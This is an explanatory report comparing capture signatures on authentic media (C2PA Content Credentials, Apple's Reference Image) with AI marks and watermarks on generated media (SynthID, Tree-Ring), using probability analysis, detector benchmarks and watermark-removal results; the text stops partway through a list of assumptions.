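# Marking Authentic Media and Marking AI-Generated Media: Two Provenance Strategies Compared

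## The two strategies and the techniques they use

The provenance of a photograph, video or sound recording is its origin and history, including which device or program made it, who handled it afterwards, and what they changed. Now that AI systems can produce convincing media, companies and governments are trying to use provenance to help people tell real recordings from artificial ones. One strategy is to mark real recordings by having the camera or phone add a capture signature, a cryptographic statement that this device recorded this file. The other is to mark artificial media by having AI systems add an AI mark to whatever they make or alter. An AI mark can be signed information stored in the file or a watermark, which is a signal hidden in the pixels or sound.

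A disputed picture from a state visit shows what each strategy could do for a viewer. When Xi Jinping came to Washington, Donald Trump shared an image of the red-carpet arrival on his social network, Truth Social. AI appears to have altered the image, according to *Trump's photo of Xi greeting carries signs of AI*, a report by the French news agency AFP. Trump's expression in it differs from the one in photographs by AFP's Brendan Smialowski and by other agencies, which show him grimacing as a bomber flies overhead.

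Suppose both pictures appear in someone's social media feed with no source attached, and that person wants to know whether a camera took them. Under the first strategy, if the agency's camera had signed its photograph and the signature was still intact, the viewer's software could confirm that a particular make of camera recorded the picture and that nobody had changed it since. For the posted image, the software could report only that it found no such signature. Under the second strategy, if the program that altered the posted image had left an AI mark, a detector could find it, but would find nothing in the agency's photograph. With either strategy, the viewer has to guess about the picture that has no signature or mark.

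### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Capture signatures and signed AI marks use the same few cryptographic techniques. The first is the hash, a short number that software computes from a file of any length. SHA2-256, a common hash function, always returns 256 bits. Changing a single pixel of a photograph produces a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

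A digital signature ties data to the holder of a private key. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key *k* that the signer keeps secret and a public key *K* that anyone may have. The signer computes a signature *s* = Sign(*k*, *d*) from some data *d*. Anyone with *K* can then run Verify(*K*, *d*, *s*), which accepts only if *s* was made with *k* and *d* has not changed since.

A viewer still has to know who holds the key *K*. A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for key holders, names the holder in a short signed document called a certificate. Web browsers use certificates of the same format to check that a bank's website belongs to the bank. A certificate is useful only to people who trust the authority that signed it, so every validator (the software that does the checking) has a trust list of the authorities it accepts.

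### How a camera makes a manifest

The main standard for applying these techniques to media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony. The coalition calls the signed record of a file's origin and edits a manifest. The public sees manifests under the name Content Credentials.

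A manifest has three layers. Assertions are individual statements about the file, the claim is a list that gathers them together, and the claim signature seals the list. The specification that C2PA publishes takes a photograph as its example, and the work inside the camera goes roughly like this:

1. The camera computes the hash of the image and stores it in an assertion, the "hard binding", which ties the manifest to this one picture.
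2. It writes further assertions. One is compulsory and records what the signer did, such as creating the file. Others are optional, such as the camera's details, its GPS position or a thumbnail.
3. It lists the assertions in a claim, along with a hash of each.
4. It signs the claim with its private key, adds its certificate, and embeds the whole package in the JPEG file.

The signature covers the picture indirectly. If *a* is the assertion that contains H(picture), and *c* is the claim that contains H(*a*), then the camera computes Sign(*k*, *c*). If an attacker alters a pixel, the picture no longer matches the hash in *a*. The attacker could change *a* to fit, but then *a* would no longer match the hash in *c*. Changing *c* as well would invalidate the signature, and only someone with the key *k* can make a new one. Attackers therefore usually try to obtain the key or trick the device into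 signing for them, rather than break the cryptography.

However, version 2.2 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification (May 2025) lets the signer exclude old-style metadata from the hash, so a caption stored in that metadata could change without breaking the match.

### How a validator checks it

The validator first checks that the manifest follows the rules of the format. If it does, the manifest is "well-formed". The validator then verifies the signature and checks that the certificate was in force and that the issuer has not revoked it. A manifest that passes these checks is "valid". If the certificate also leads back to an authority on the trust list, the manifest is "trusted". Separately, the validator recomputes the hash of the picture and compares it with the stored one, because a valid manifest could be in the wrong file.

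A credential can be valid without being trusted. Anyone can set up a certificate authority, issue a certificate in the name of a well-known camera maker, and sign an AI image with it. The signature would be mathematically valid. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) explains "valid" to users as meaning that nobody has tampered with the file or its record, though the signer may not be on the trust list. C2PA runs its own trust list instead of using the browsers' lists. Its technical working group explains in C2PA (2025) that media provenance is a different problem, in which it is crucial that only trusted entities can issue credentials.

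Certificates expire, so a manifest needs a time-stamp to stay valid afterwards. To create one, a separate trusted authority signs a statement that the file and manifest existed at a given moment, which lets a later validator confirm that the certificate was still valid then. Getting a time-stamp requires an internet connection, which a camera in the field often lacks. Someone can add one later, but only before the certificate expires. Without a time-stamp, the manifest becomes invalid when the certificate expires, even if the picture has not changed.

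Almost every published news photograph has been cropped or toned, and either edit changes the hash. An editing program that supports the standard therefore adds a new manifest to those already in the file, as C2PA's implementation guidance describes. A viewer's validator can check only the newest manifest against the picture, because the camera's original pixels are usually gone, so the editing program validates the camera's manifest when it imports the picture and records the result. The viewer of a cropped photograph relies on the editing software's signed report that the file once had a valid camera signature.

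News organisations may remove a camera's signature before publishing a photograph. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, warns that a manifest can contain locations and capture times that endanger photographers and their sources. Until tools for redacting such details are widespread, IPTC (2026) recommends that publishers strip every existing manifest when they publish and attach a new one containing only information they are willing to vouch for. If an agency followed this advice with Smialowski's photograph, viewers would find the agency's assurance but no camera signature. Under the current rules, the new manifest's own signature belongs to the hardware or software that made it, so a publisher who wants to be identified has to add a separate statement of identity with a second certificate.

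### Watermarks, fingerprints and ordinary metadata

A manifest is stored beside the picture in the file, so a copy of the picture alone, such as a screenshot, loses it. To add a watermark, an encoder changes the pixels or the sound too slightly for people to notice, and a matching decoder looks for the pattern these changes form. A robust watermark can survive cropping, recompression and screenshots, but it holds very little data, often just an identifier that points to a fuller record elsewhere. Detection is statistical, so a decoder will sometimes miss a watermark or report one that isn't there. Anyone can verify a manifest's signature with the public key, but many watermark owners keep the decoder to themselves or license it to selected partners, because a published method is easier to defeat.

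Both techniques differ from the metadata that digital photographs have carried for decades, such as the Exif fields for date, lens and exposure. No signature protects those fields, and free software can rewrite them in seconds. A manifest can include the same information, but a validator will detect any change to it. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report by a Microsoft study group, warns that laws requiring platforms to display any "widely adopted" kind of provenance data could spread manipulated Exif fields along with signed records.

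Fingerprinting identifies a recording without adding anything to the file. Software computes a "soft" hash from the recording's general look or sound, so that a resized or recompressed copy gives nearly the same number, and searches for that number in a database of known files. A cryptographic hash, by contrast, is useful because it changes when the file does. A match can lead back to a lost manifest, but it can also be a coincidence, and Young and colleagues advise having a person check possible matches. Fingerprinting also can't identify a picture that nobody has registered.

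### What is marked, and with which technique

Signed metadata and watermarks can each go on authentic media or on AI-made media, which gives four combinations.

| | Authentic media | AI-made media |
|---|---|---|
| **Signed metadata** | A camera or phone signs a manifest recording that it captured the file (a capture signature) | An AI system signs a manifest recording that it made or altered the file (an AI mark) |
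| **Watermark** | A device or publisher hides an identifier in the picture or sound that leads back to the signed manifest | An AI system hides a signal in its output that its own detector recognises (an AI mark) |

C2PA serves both strategies. People often contrast it with watermarking as if C2PA were the strategy for real media and watermarking the strategy for AI, but this confuses techniques with strategies. In a blog post on the standard, Microsoft researcher Christian Paquin (2025) describes how a photographer's camera can embed signed provenance in a picture. The post illustrates this with what looks like a picture of a photographer, but the image came from Microsoft's Copilot, which had attached Content Credentials to it. The two kinds of manifest have the same structure, pass through the same validator and can rely on the same trust list. They differ mainly in one field, the digital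 source type, which records capture by a camera in one case and the output of a trained algorithm in the other.

Lawmakers add to the confusion by using the word "watermarking" inconsistently. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) analysed 49 legislative and policy documents from the United States and the European Union. In some of them, "watermarking" meant only invisible signals. In others, it also included metadata, or every possible method of tracing where content came from. A legal requirement for "watermarks" may therefore mean a hidden signal or a signed manifest, depending on who drafted the law. The comparison between the two strategies concerns the columns of the table, which separate marking what cameras record from marking what AI systems produce, and whether one helps people more than the other. The choice of technique matters too, mainly because it affects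 how a mark gets lost and who can fake it.

### From signing cameras to labelled AI output

Marking authentic media is a much older idea than marking AI-generated media. In 1993 Gary Friedman, an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, proposed a "trustworthy digital camera" that would use a built-in private key to sign the hash of every photograph it took. The concern then was retouching software. The current work began in 2019, when Adobe founded the Content Authenticity Initiative to promote provenance technology. Around the same time, a Microsoft Research team was building a prototype to certify that news reports and videos reached the public exactly as the publisher had released them. These efforts came together in C2PA in 2021. The coalition introduced its official trust list in January 2024, and in June 2025 it launched a programme that tests whether products follow the standard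 and meet security requirements.

Manifests were designed to let publishers vouch for their work, but companies later began using them to disclose AI-generated media as well. Adobe's image generator, Firefly, began attaching them in 2023, OpenAI's followed in early 2024, and Google and Microsoft were doing the same by mid-2026. Google also puts its own watermark, SynthID, into images from its Gemini model, and OpenAI has announced that it will adopt SynthID. Young and colleagues expect attention to shift back towards authentic media as AI content comes to outnumber it, and they call "certifying reality itself" a priority. Their employer helped to found C2PA, so this may be advocacy as well as a forecast.

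### Provenance and truth

Under either strategy, a valid mark shows less than people tend to assume. A valid signature identifies a signer and shows that the file has not changed since it was signed, but it does not show that the scene was what it appears to be. A camera signs a photograph of actors staging a riot, or of a screen showing one, just as it signs a photograph of a real riot. A signature also does not verify the text that accompanies a picture, so a genuine, signed photograph of one year's flood can be reused as evidence of another's. C2PA concedes in its plain-language explainer that provenance information alone cannot tell anyone whether content is "true, accurate or factual". The Washington photograph has a milder version of the problem. A signature could establish that Trump's face really took on that expression for a fraction of a second, but not that the expression was a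 fair picture of how the ceremony went.

Similarly, an AI mark does not show that a picture is false. The C2PA standard lets software record small AI edits as well as large ones, so a genuine photograph may carry an AI mark because its owner used AI to remove dust. Most of the scene in the image that Trump posted may well be real. Young and colleagues would like validators to show where in the picture the edits lie, because viewers who know only that AI was involved cannot tell whether it changed the sky or the face. IPTC stresses that a validator reads what the maker of the file declared and confirms that nobody has altered the declaration. It does not examine the picture for traces of AI.

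Most files have no mark to read, and the standard's supporters disagree about how to treat them. According to C2PA's deployment guidance, the result "No Content Credentials found" means that either no conformant tool made the file or something stripped the credentials before it reached the viewer. The guidance advises caution with such files. The coalition's explainer answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without credentials, and adds that nobody should judge a file purely on whether it has them. IPTC hopes that a missing manifest will one day be enough by itself to suggest that content might not be trustworthy. That depends on how many genuine files still carry a mark when viewers see them, because as long as most do not, viewers should expect an honest photograph to lack one.

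## Probability analysis: what a mark or its absence shows as generators improve

Most files carry no mark, but a missing mark can still help a viewer judge whether a file is genuine if they know roughly how often genuine and AI-made files carry one. If nearly every AI-made picture had an AI mark, a picture without one would probably be genuine, but if hardly any did, the missing mark would be almost no evidence either way. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives a way to calculate the probability that an unmarked file is genuine.

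### The formula and some worked numbers

Consider only files whose authenticity someone disputes, and let π be the share of them that are AI-made. Four more rates describe the marks:

- *a* is the chance that an authentic file carries a valid capture signature when the viewer sees it.
- *f* is the chance that an AI-made file carries one, because someone stole a key, tricked a camera or photographed a screen showing the fake.
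- *w* is the chance that an AI-made file carries a detectable AI mark.
- *v* is the chance that an authentic file carries one, whether through a detector's error, a forgery or a small AI edit.

The rates *a* and *w* are the coverage of the two strategies. Real files can carry both kinds of mark, but the algebra is simpler if no file does. An AI-made file is then unmarked with probability 1 − *w* − *f*, and an authentic file with probability 1 − *a* − *v*. Weighting each by its share of the disputed files gives the chance that an unmarked file is AI-made:

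P(AI-made | unmarked) = π(1 − *w* − *f*) / [π(1 − *w* − *f*) + (1 − π)(1 − *a* − *v*)]

The table applies the formula to three situations, with π = 0.5 and *v* = 0 throughout. The inputs are illustrative values, not measurements.

| Situation | *a* | *f* | *w* | Chance that an unmarked file is AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few cameras sign, and half of AI-made files keep a mark | 0.02 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
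| Few cameras sign, and deceivers remove most AI marks | 0.02 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Most authentic files keep a signature, and AI marks are rare | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

In each of three situations, half of 1,000 disputed files are AI-made. In the first, 250 AI-made files have lost their mark or never had one, and 490 authentic files have no signature. About a third of the unmarked files are therefore AI-made, so a missing mark is mildly reassuring. In the second, 475 AI-made files and 490 authentic ones are unmarked. Finding no mark lowers the probability that a file is AI-made only from 50% to 49%, so the check is almost worthless. In the third, 470 AI-made files are unmarked but only 50 authentic ones are, so an unmarked file is probably AI-made, even though AI marks are about as rare as in the second.

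Partial adoption of signing achieves much less. With the other inputs from the third situation, the probability that an unmarked file is AI-made is 0.65 when half of authentic files are signed and 0.76 when 70% are. This probability rises faster as fewer authentic files remain unsigned, so the last gains in coverage matter most. If instead 99% of AI-made files kept a mark and few cameras signed their files, an unmarked file would have only a 0.01 chance of being AI-made, and viewers could trust it. Either strategy could make a missing mark informative, but only with nearly complete coverage.

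When a file does carry a capture signature, the calculation is different:

P(authentic | capture signature) = (1 − π)*a* / [(1 − π)*a* + π*f*]

With *f* = 0.01, this probability is 0.99 when *a* = 0.9 but only 0.67 when *a* = 0.02. The same 1,000 files would include five forged signatures in both cases, but 450 genuine ones when *a* = 0.9 and only 10 when *a* = 0.02. The result depends on the ratio of *a* to *f*. If only one AI-made file in 10,000 carried a forged signature, the probability would be above 0.99 even at *a* = 0.02, so rare signatures can still be reliable. However, *f* is unlikely to stay fixed, because forgers gain more from faking signatures as people trust them more.

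### Opposite adversaries

Someone who passes off an AI-made picture as real wants to remove its AI mark and would like to add a capture signature, so designers of AI marks worry mainly about removal and designers of signatures about forgery. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, call AI watermarks "functionally opposite" to digital signatures. A signature should become invalid when anyone alters the file, whereas a watermark has to survive alteration.

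Removing an AI mark is usually easier than forging a capture signature. The deceiver has the file, can work on it in private for as long as they like, and is left with a file that looks like any other unmarked one. A forger needs a key or a device that will sign the fake, and the signature may help investigators trace the device or product that made it.

Someone who wants to discredit a genuine recording can easily strip its signature but has to add an AI mark, which may also be easy. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who uses an AI tool to make one trivial change to a real photograph. The tool then adds an accurate record that AI modified the picture, and a poorly designed display could present this to viewers as "AI-generated".

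The rates *a* and *w* therefore depend on different people. Authentic disputed files come largely from people who want to be believed, such as news agencies or witnesses to a crime. They have a reason to turn signing on and keep the signature intact. If *a* is low, it is mainly because their cameras lack the feature, a platform strips the signature, or signing would put them at risk. Better equipment and platforms could raise *a* without the cooperation of deceivers.

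Let *d* be the share of AI-made disputed files that come from determined deceivers, and suppose that 5% of their files keep an AI mark, compared with 80% of everyone else's. The share of all AI-made disputed files that keep a mark is then *w* = 0.8(1 − *d*) + 0.05*d*, which is 0.5 when *d* = 0.4 and 0.05 when *d* = 1. The first two situations in the table could therefore involve the same generators and watermark, used by different people. Coverage can be high across all AI output but very low among the most damaging fakes.

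Some people who spread fakes are careless, though. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected AI images that had circulated online, many of them as evidence for false claims. One still had the visible watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and fact-checkers had reported a watermark in another. The collection includes only images with documented evidence of AI use, which favours marked ones, so it can't be used to estimate *w*. But it shows that an AI mark can identify some fakes after they have spread.

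### Graceful degradation

In engineering, a system degrades gracefully if it loses performance gradually as conditions worsen, instead of failing all at once. For provenance, conditions worsen as generators improve. A strategy degrades gracefully if better fakes only slowly reduce what viewers can infer from a mark or its absence, and if its operators can contain and repair failures.

Better and cheaper generators are likely to raise π, the AI-made share of disputed files. If π rises to 0.9, an unmarked file in the second situation has a 0.90 chance of being AI-made, but this is almost entirely due to the number of fakes in circulation, not the missing mark. Capture signatures also become less reliable, because the same *f* applied to more fakes produces more forgeries. With *f* = 0.01, the chance that a signed file is authentic falls from 0.99 to 0.91 when *a* = 0.9, and from 0.67 to 0.18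 when *a* = 0.02. Although capture signatures don't depend on how realistic fakes look, they still need either high coverage or very few forgeries to remain reliable when fakes are common.

### Visible clues and AI-detection classifiers

Besides checking for marks, viewers can look for visible mistakes or use an AI-detection classifier, which is software trained to recognise the unintended traces that generators leave in pictures. Both methods depend on flaws in the generator, so both are likely to become less reliable as generators improve.

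*AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on images from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026, matched with real photographs of similar subjects. Most of the 15 classifiers tested as released scored near 50%, no better than chance. Three of them caught at most 0.2% of the AI images because they classified nearly everything as real. A classifier that the team trained on a small sample from the same 26 generators reached 88.5%, but its accuracy fell to about 70% and 68% on two other collections. Retraining helps, but developers have to repeat it as new generators appear.

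The decline varies by classifier and generator. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares the same classifiers on old and new generators. B-Free scored 98.9% on Stable Diffusion 1.3, an early open model, but 72.1% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and only 60.2% on the earlier GPT-Image-1.5. DeFake fell only from 79.8% to 75.3%. Accuracy may depend as much on how closely a generator resembles those in the training data as on how good its pictures are.

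There is also evidence that classifiers can keep up. *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) presents one that was trained on images from a single generator and averages 97% across seven benchmarks, with no score below 95%. On the benchmarks made of images found online, most of the other classifiers tested scored 46% to 75%. This is a strong result, but earlier classifiers have scored just as well before being tested on harder images. Yu and colleagues built one that averaged 95% on eight existing collections but scored 61% on their own.

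Their test is closest to the situation of a viewer with a disputed picture. It contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of related subjects. Ten visual classifiers averaged 58% balanced accuracy, which weights real and AI images equally. Small edits were especially hard to detect. In one case, someone had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 systems tested, which included general-purpose AI models, correctly told the edited version from the original.

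The formula can also use these error rates if a classifier's mistakes are unrelated to whether a file carries a mark. The average visual classifier flagged 27.6% of the AI images and 11.6% of the photographs, so a flag multiplies the odds that a picture is AI-made by about 2.4. In the second situation above, a flag raises the chance from 0.49 to 0.70, while the absence of one lowers it only to 0.44. The best system, Google's general-purpose model Gemini-3.8-Flash, flagged 60% of the AI images and 1.6% of the photographs. A flag from it would raise the chance to 0.97 and the absence of one would lower it to 0.28, which are far larger changes than a missing mark produces.

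So better AI can help the people checking pictures too. The eight general-purpose models averaged 73% balanced accuracy, partly by drawing on information about events. When shown a cropped picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, Kimi-K3 flagged it, citing in its explanation that the sign had survived the wildfire. Such information is less useful for a picture of a dented car in an insurance claim, which has no public history to compare it with. Some models may also have been trained on the circulated fakes. Some of their success depended on the text and visible AI marks around the picture. On 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation and the text describing the claim, the share of fakes these models caught fell by 45 percentage points on average.

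Deliberate attacks make classifiers even less dependable. Young and colleagues estimate that accuracy could be about 95% when the generator is known and nobody has tried to fool the classifier, but below 70% for off-the-shelf tools. In Microsoft's experiments, training on manipulated images cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 41% to 2%. But Young and colleagues also point out that people trust a classifier more as it becomes more accurate, so its remaining mistakes can do more damage.

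### How the marks themselves degrade

An AI mark depends on the generator adding it and on the mark surviving, so a watermark can work as well in a perfect picture as in a clumsy one. When only a few commercial services could make a convincing fake, a deceiver had to use one of them and then deal with its mark. Once an unmarked generator is good enough for the purpose, the deceiver can use it to avoid the mark, even if the marked services still make better pictures. *w* therefore falls as the best unmarked generators improve, whatever the leading companies do. Young and colleagues expect malicious content from open-source models to carry no disclosure. Removal tools are also improving, and Young and colleagues cite laboratory attacks that remove watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of quality.

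AI marks could also become less informative if they appeared on many authentic files. Some photo apps apply AI touch-ups without the user noticing. If 30% of authentic disputed files and 50% of AI-made ones carried an AI mark, a marked file would have only a 0.63 chance of being AI-made at π = 0.5. The viewer would then need to know what the AI had changed.

Better generators weaken capture signatures less. Making a fake more realistic does not make it easier to compute a valid signature for it. Generators could still weaken the strategy indirectly, by raising *f* or by making "authentic" photographs harder to define.

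*f* would rise if AI helped attackers find flaws in cameras and phones faster than manufacturers could repair them. If *f* rose from 0.01 to 0.1, the chance that a signed file is authentic would fall from 0.99 to 0.90 at *a* = 0.9, and from 0.67 to 0.17 at *a* = 0.02. On most personal computers, as Young and colleagues explain, the owner can replace any program, including the one that writes the manifest. Hardware may stop the owner from copying the signing key, but it does little to stop an unauthorised program from using it. A computer could therefore validly sign a false statement that a camera took the picture. Current phones isolate programs better.

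Graceful degradation also depends on what happens after a break-in. In September 2026 Apple introduced Reference Image, an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro in which the image sensor signs its raw data before the data leaves the hardware. *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's description of a revocation system that can cancel a single photograph or every photograph from a particular sensor. If an attacker extracts the key from one phone, Apple can withdraw trust from that phone's pictures without affecting anyone else's. By contrast, nobody can recall every copy of an unmarked generator once people have downloaded it.

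Revocation works only if somebody notices the problem. According to *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026), Apple also uses a private AI model to check whether the raw data looks like the output of its sensors, and can revoke a sensor whose pictures drift too far from what it should produce. The signature either verifies or doesn't, but this check gives only a probability. It somewhat resembles an AI-detection classifier, and attackers who learn to imitate raw sensor data could weaken it in the same way.

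The other threat to signing is that most photographs may soon contain some AI editing. Young and colleagues expect most media to mix real and synthetic material. A camera can sign what it recorded, but the picture viewers see may differ in important ways. Apple (2026) notes that software heavily processes even ordinary photographs. Reference Image deals with this by keeping two versions: an ordinary photo that the photographer can edit freely, and a reference image that shows what the sensor captured, with only the processing needed to make it viewable. A person erased from the ordinary photo would still appear in the reference image. This helps only if the photographer chose the special mode beforehand and viewers can see the reference image.

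### The argument over certifying reality first

Like Young and colleagues, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wants to put authentic media first. He expects platforms to get worse at identifying AI content as it gets better at imitating reality. In a post reported in Engadget's *Instagram chief*, he wrote that "it will be more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media", and suggested that camera makers sign images at capture.

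One argument for signing is that it needs the cooperation of honest people and the companies that supply them, whereas AI marking needs the cooperation of the makers of every generator a deceiver might choose. A signature can also be useful before most cameras sign, provided forgeries are rare enough. Signing most helps people whose real recordings are challenged. Gregory and his colleagues at WITNESS, a human rights organisation, began building tools for verifiable recording about fifteen years ago because people were dismissing real footage from places like Syria as false. AI marking offers little help in such cases, because the absence of an AI mark doesn't show that footage is real if *w* is low, and a classifier's verdict can be disputed. Young and colleagues conclude that only a digital signature on the original file gives trustworthy protection against the charge that a real recording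 is fake.

Engadget objects that Mosseri's proposal would leave the work of establishing authenticity to camera makers, after Instagram's owner, Meta, admitted that it can't reliably detect AI content on its own platform. The objection is reasonable, because a camera's signature helps viewers only if platforms keep and display it. It is a weaker argument against signing itself, which could still be the better approach even if its supporters find it convenient.

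A more serious reply is that certifying some real media casts doubt on the rest. In WITNESS's *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide* (2025), Jacobo Castellanos argues that a significant part of online content will always lack traceable provenance and should not be automatically discredited. The blog post *Challenges in Digital Content Authentication and the Persistent Battle Against Fakes* goes further, arguing that a missing signature does not show a file to be fake unless everyone has adopted signing. It says this will never happen, and gives the example of photographers who still love their antique Leicas.

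The formula only partly supports this. A missing signature never proves that a file is fake, but at 90% coverage it is already strong evidence. Supporters of signing also can't simply ask viewers to ignore a missing signature. Susser and colleagues point out that people who strip signed metadata from AI-made files will be deterred only if its absence is a reason for suspicion, which would require metadata on all content, real and synthetic. The same holds for fakes that never had metadata. But if viewers treat a missing mark as suspicious, they will also suspect honest people who have no way to sign. Young and colleagues expect this scepticism to grow as marks become familiar, and recommend other evidence in cases such as a citizen's recording of an atrocity.

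Coverage also differs widely between people. Suppose 90% of authentic disputed files carry a signature overall, but only 10% of those from a region where people use old phones. With the other inputs from the third situation, an unmarked file has a 0.90 chance of being AI-made on average, but only 0.51 if it comes from that region. A viewer who applied the 0.90 figure to files from there would reject real recordings about as often as fakes. To interpret a missing signature fairly, the viewer would need to know whether the person who made the recording could have signed it.

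## Proofs and laboratory tests of watermark removal and forgery

How much an AI mark helps a viewer depends on the share of AI-made files that keep one (*w* in the formula above) and the share of authentic files that wrongly carry one (*v*). A screenshot of a file loses its signed metadata. Engineers design watermarks to be harder to remove. Researchers have tested many of them, most of which follow one of two designs.

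### An encoder and a decoder trained together

In SynthID, Google's watermark, the encoder and the decoder are both neural networks. The decoder gives each picture a score for whether the watermark is there. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, explain how their team at Google DeepMind trains the two networks together. In outline, each round of training goes like this:

1. The encoder adds the watermark to a picture.
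2. Software alters the marked picture at random, for example by cropping, rotating or compressing it, and alters an unmarked picture in the same way.
3. The decoder scores both pictures.
4. The training procedure adjusts both networks so that the decoder tells the two apart more reliably, while the marked picture stays close to the original.

If *f* is the encoder, *g* the decoder and τ a random alteration, training looks for the networks that minimise the average of

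ℓ(*g*(τ(*f*(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(*g*(τ(*x*)), −1), subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε

over many pictures *x*. Here ℓ is a penalty for wrong answers, +1 means "marked", −1 means "unmarked", and *d* measures how different two pictures look. The limit ε controls a trade-off, because a stronger watermark is easier to detect but also easier to see. A benchmark called *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) shows the trade-off for PixelSeal, an open watermark of the same general type. At a low strength, PixelSeal's decoder read 98.8% of the hidden bits correctly after JPEG compression, and the marked pictures scored 48.3 decibels for closeness to the originals. At a higher strength it read 99.9%, but closeness fell to 40.1 decibels.

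The networks learn the hidden pattern during training, and it can differ from picture to picture. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use it with any image generator, including future ones. Google can improve the decoder at any time, but it can't recall pictures that an older encoder has marked. A weakness in an encoder therefore lasts as long as those pictures circulate.

SynthID-O, the version that Google offers to partners, also holds a 136-bit message. Reading the whole message is harder than detecting the watermark. In Google's tests, the decoder read 99.59% of bits correctly, averaged over many everyday alterations. If errors were independent across bits, all 136 would be read correctly in only 0.9959¹³⁶ = 57% of pictures. In practice, errors probably cluster in the most damaged pictures, and error-correcting codes can fix some errors. Still, a detector will sometimes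 find the watermark without recovering the record it points to.

### A pattern in the starting noise

The other design leaves the finished picture alone and changes how the generator makes it. Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, introduced an early version for diffusion models, which start from an array of random noise and turn it into a picture by removing the noise in steps. Tree-Ring hides a pattern in the starting noise:

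1. The generator draws random noise and applies a Fourier transform, which describes the noise as a sum of waves of different frequencies.
2. It replaces the values in a small circle around the lowest frequencies with a secret key, a set of concentric rings with one value along each ring.
3. It reverses the transform, and the diffusion model makes a picture from the result as usual.
4. To check a picture later, the model's owner runs the model backwards, estimates the starting noise and looks for the rings.

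The last step is possible because Tree-Ring uses a sampling method that adds no further randomness. The owner can therefore approximately retrace the path from picture to noise, even without knowing the user's prompt. The watermark slightly changes the scene's layout, in ways that look like ordinary variation between pictures. Wen and colleagues chose rings because rotating a picture also rotates its Fourier transform, and a ring looks the same after rotation.

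The detector computes

η = (1/σ²) Σ |*k*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ|²

where *k*ᵢ are the key's values, *y*ᵢ are the estimated values in the same circle, and σ² is the average of |*y*ᵢ|². A small η means a close match. In an unmarked picture the *y*ᵢ look like random noise, so η follows a known distribution (a noncentral chi-squared). From this the owner can calculate a *p*-value, the chance that an unmarked picture would match the key this closely by luck.

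In the original tests, on 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked pictures from Stable Diffusion 2, the detector found every undamaged marked picture at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Averaged over undamaged pictures and six kinds of damage, it found 69% of marked pictures, compared with 45% for the best of the older methods tested. Wen and colleagues also report a 0.975 chance that a random marked picture scores better than a random unmarked one, which is close to the perfect score of 1 even though the detector missed about three in ten marked pictures at a usable threshold.

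Later tests of Tree-Ring were less favourable. *Invisible Watermarks* (2024) describes a reimplementation that matched the original almost exactly on untouched pictures. On rotated pictures it scored 0.463 on the same measure, no better than guessing, whereas the original paper reported 0.935. In *SAMP* (2026), a comparison of newer methods, Tree-Ring's accuracy was 0.98 on clean pictures and 0.87 after JPEG compression, but 0.06 after cropping and 0.03 after rotation. The two papers use different measures, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but both results suggest that running the model backwards no longer recovers the original noise after a picture's geometry changes.

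Tree-Ring is also poorly suited to platforms, because only someone with the model can check for the watermark, and running a diffusion model backwards is slow. Gowal and colleagues prefer a trained decoder partly because they expect detectors to run far more often than encoders, with social networks and search engines checking most of what people share.

### Choosing a threshold

Whichever design they use, operators have to decide how strong a match must be before they report a watermark. As an illustration, suppose that match scores average 0 for unmarked pictures, 4 for marked pictures with light damage, and 2 for marked pictures with heavy damage, and that each group's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

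| False alarms on unmarked pictures | Threshold | Watermarks missed after light damage | Watermarks missed after heavy damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 18% | 86% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.75 | 77% | 99.7% |

A platform that checked a million authentic photographs a day at the middle threshold would wrongly label about 1,000 of them as AI-made. The strictest threshold would cut that to about one, but the platform would then miss three-quarters of the lightly damaged AI pictures. The table also shows why removal can be easy. An attacker only has to weaken a watermark until its score falls below the threshold.

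Google sets its threshold by comparing a picture's score with the scores of *n* unmarked pictures set aside for this purpose. If *m* of them score at least as high as the picture, the *p*-value is (1 + *m*)/(*n* + 1). For example, if 4 of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high, the *p*-value is 0.0005. The system can also decline to answer when the evidence is unclear. These error rates hold only if the unmarked pictures resemble the ones people later submit.

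### Why no watermark can resist every attacker

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under two assumptions, strong watermarks are impossible. They call a watermark "strong" if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without a significant loss of quality, and "weak" if it resists only a specified set of changes.

To state the result, let a generator answer a prompt *x* with a marked output *y*, and let Q(*x*, *y*) be a score between 0 and 1 for how good that answer is. A detector uses a secret key *k*. The attacker succeeds by producing an output *y*′ that the detector does not flag, with Q(*x*, *y*′) ≥ Q(*x*, *y*). The assumptions are:

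- **The attacker can judge quality.** Given any output, the attacker can find out its score Q.
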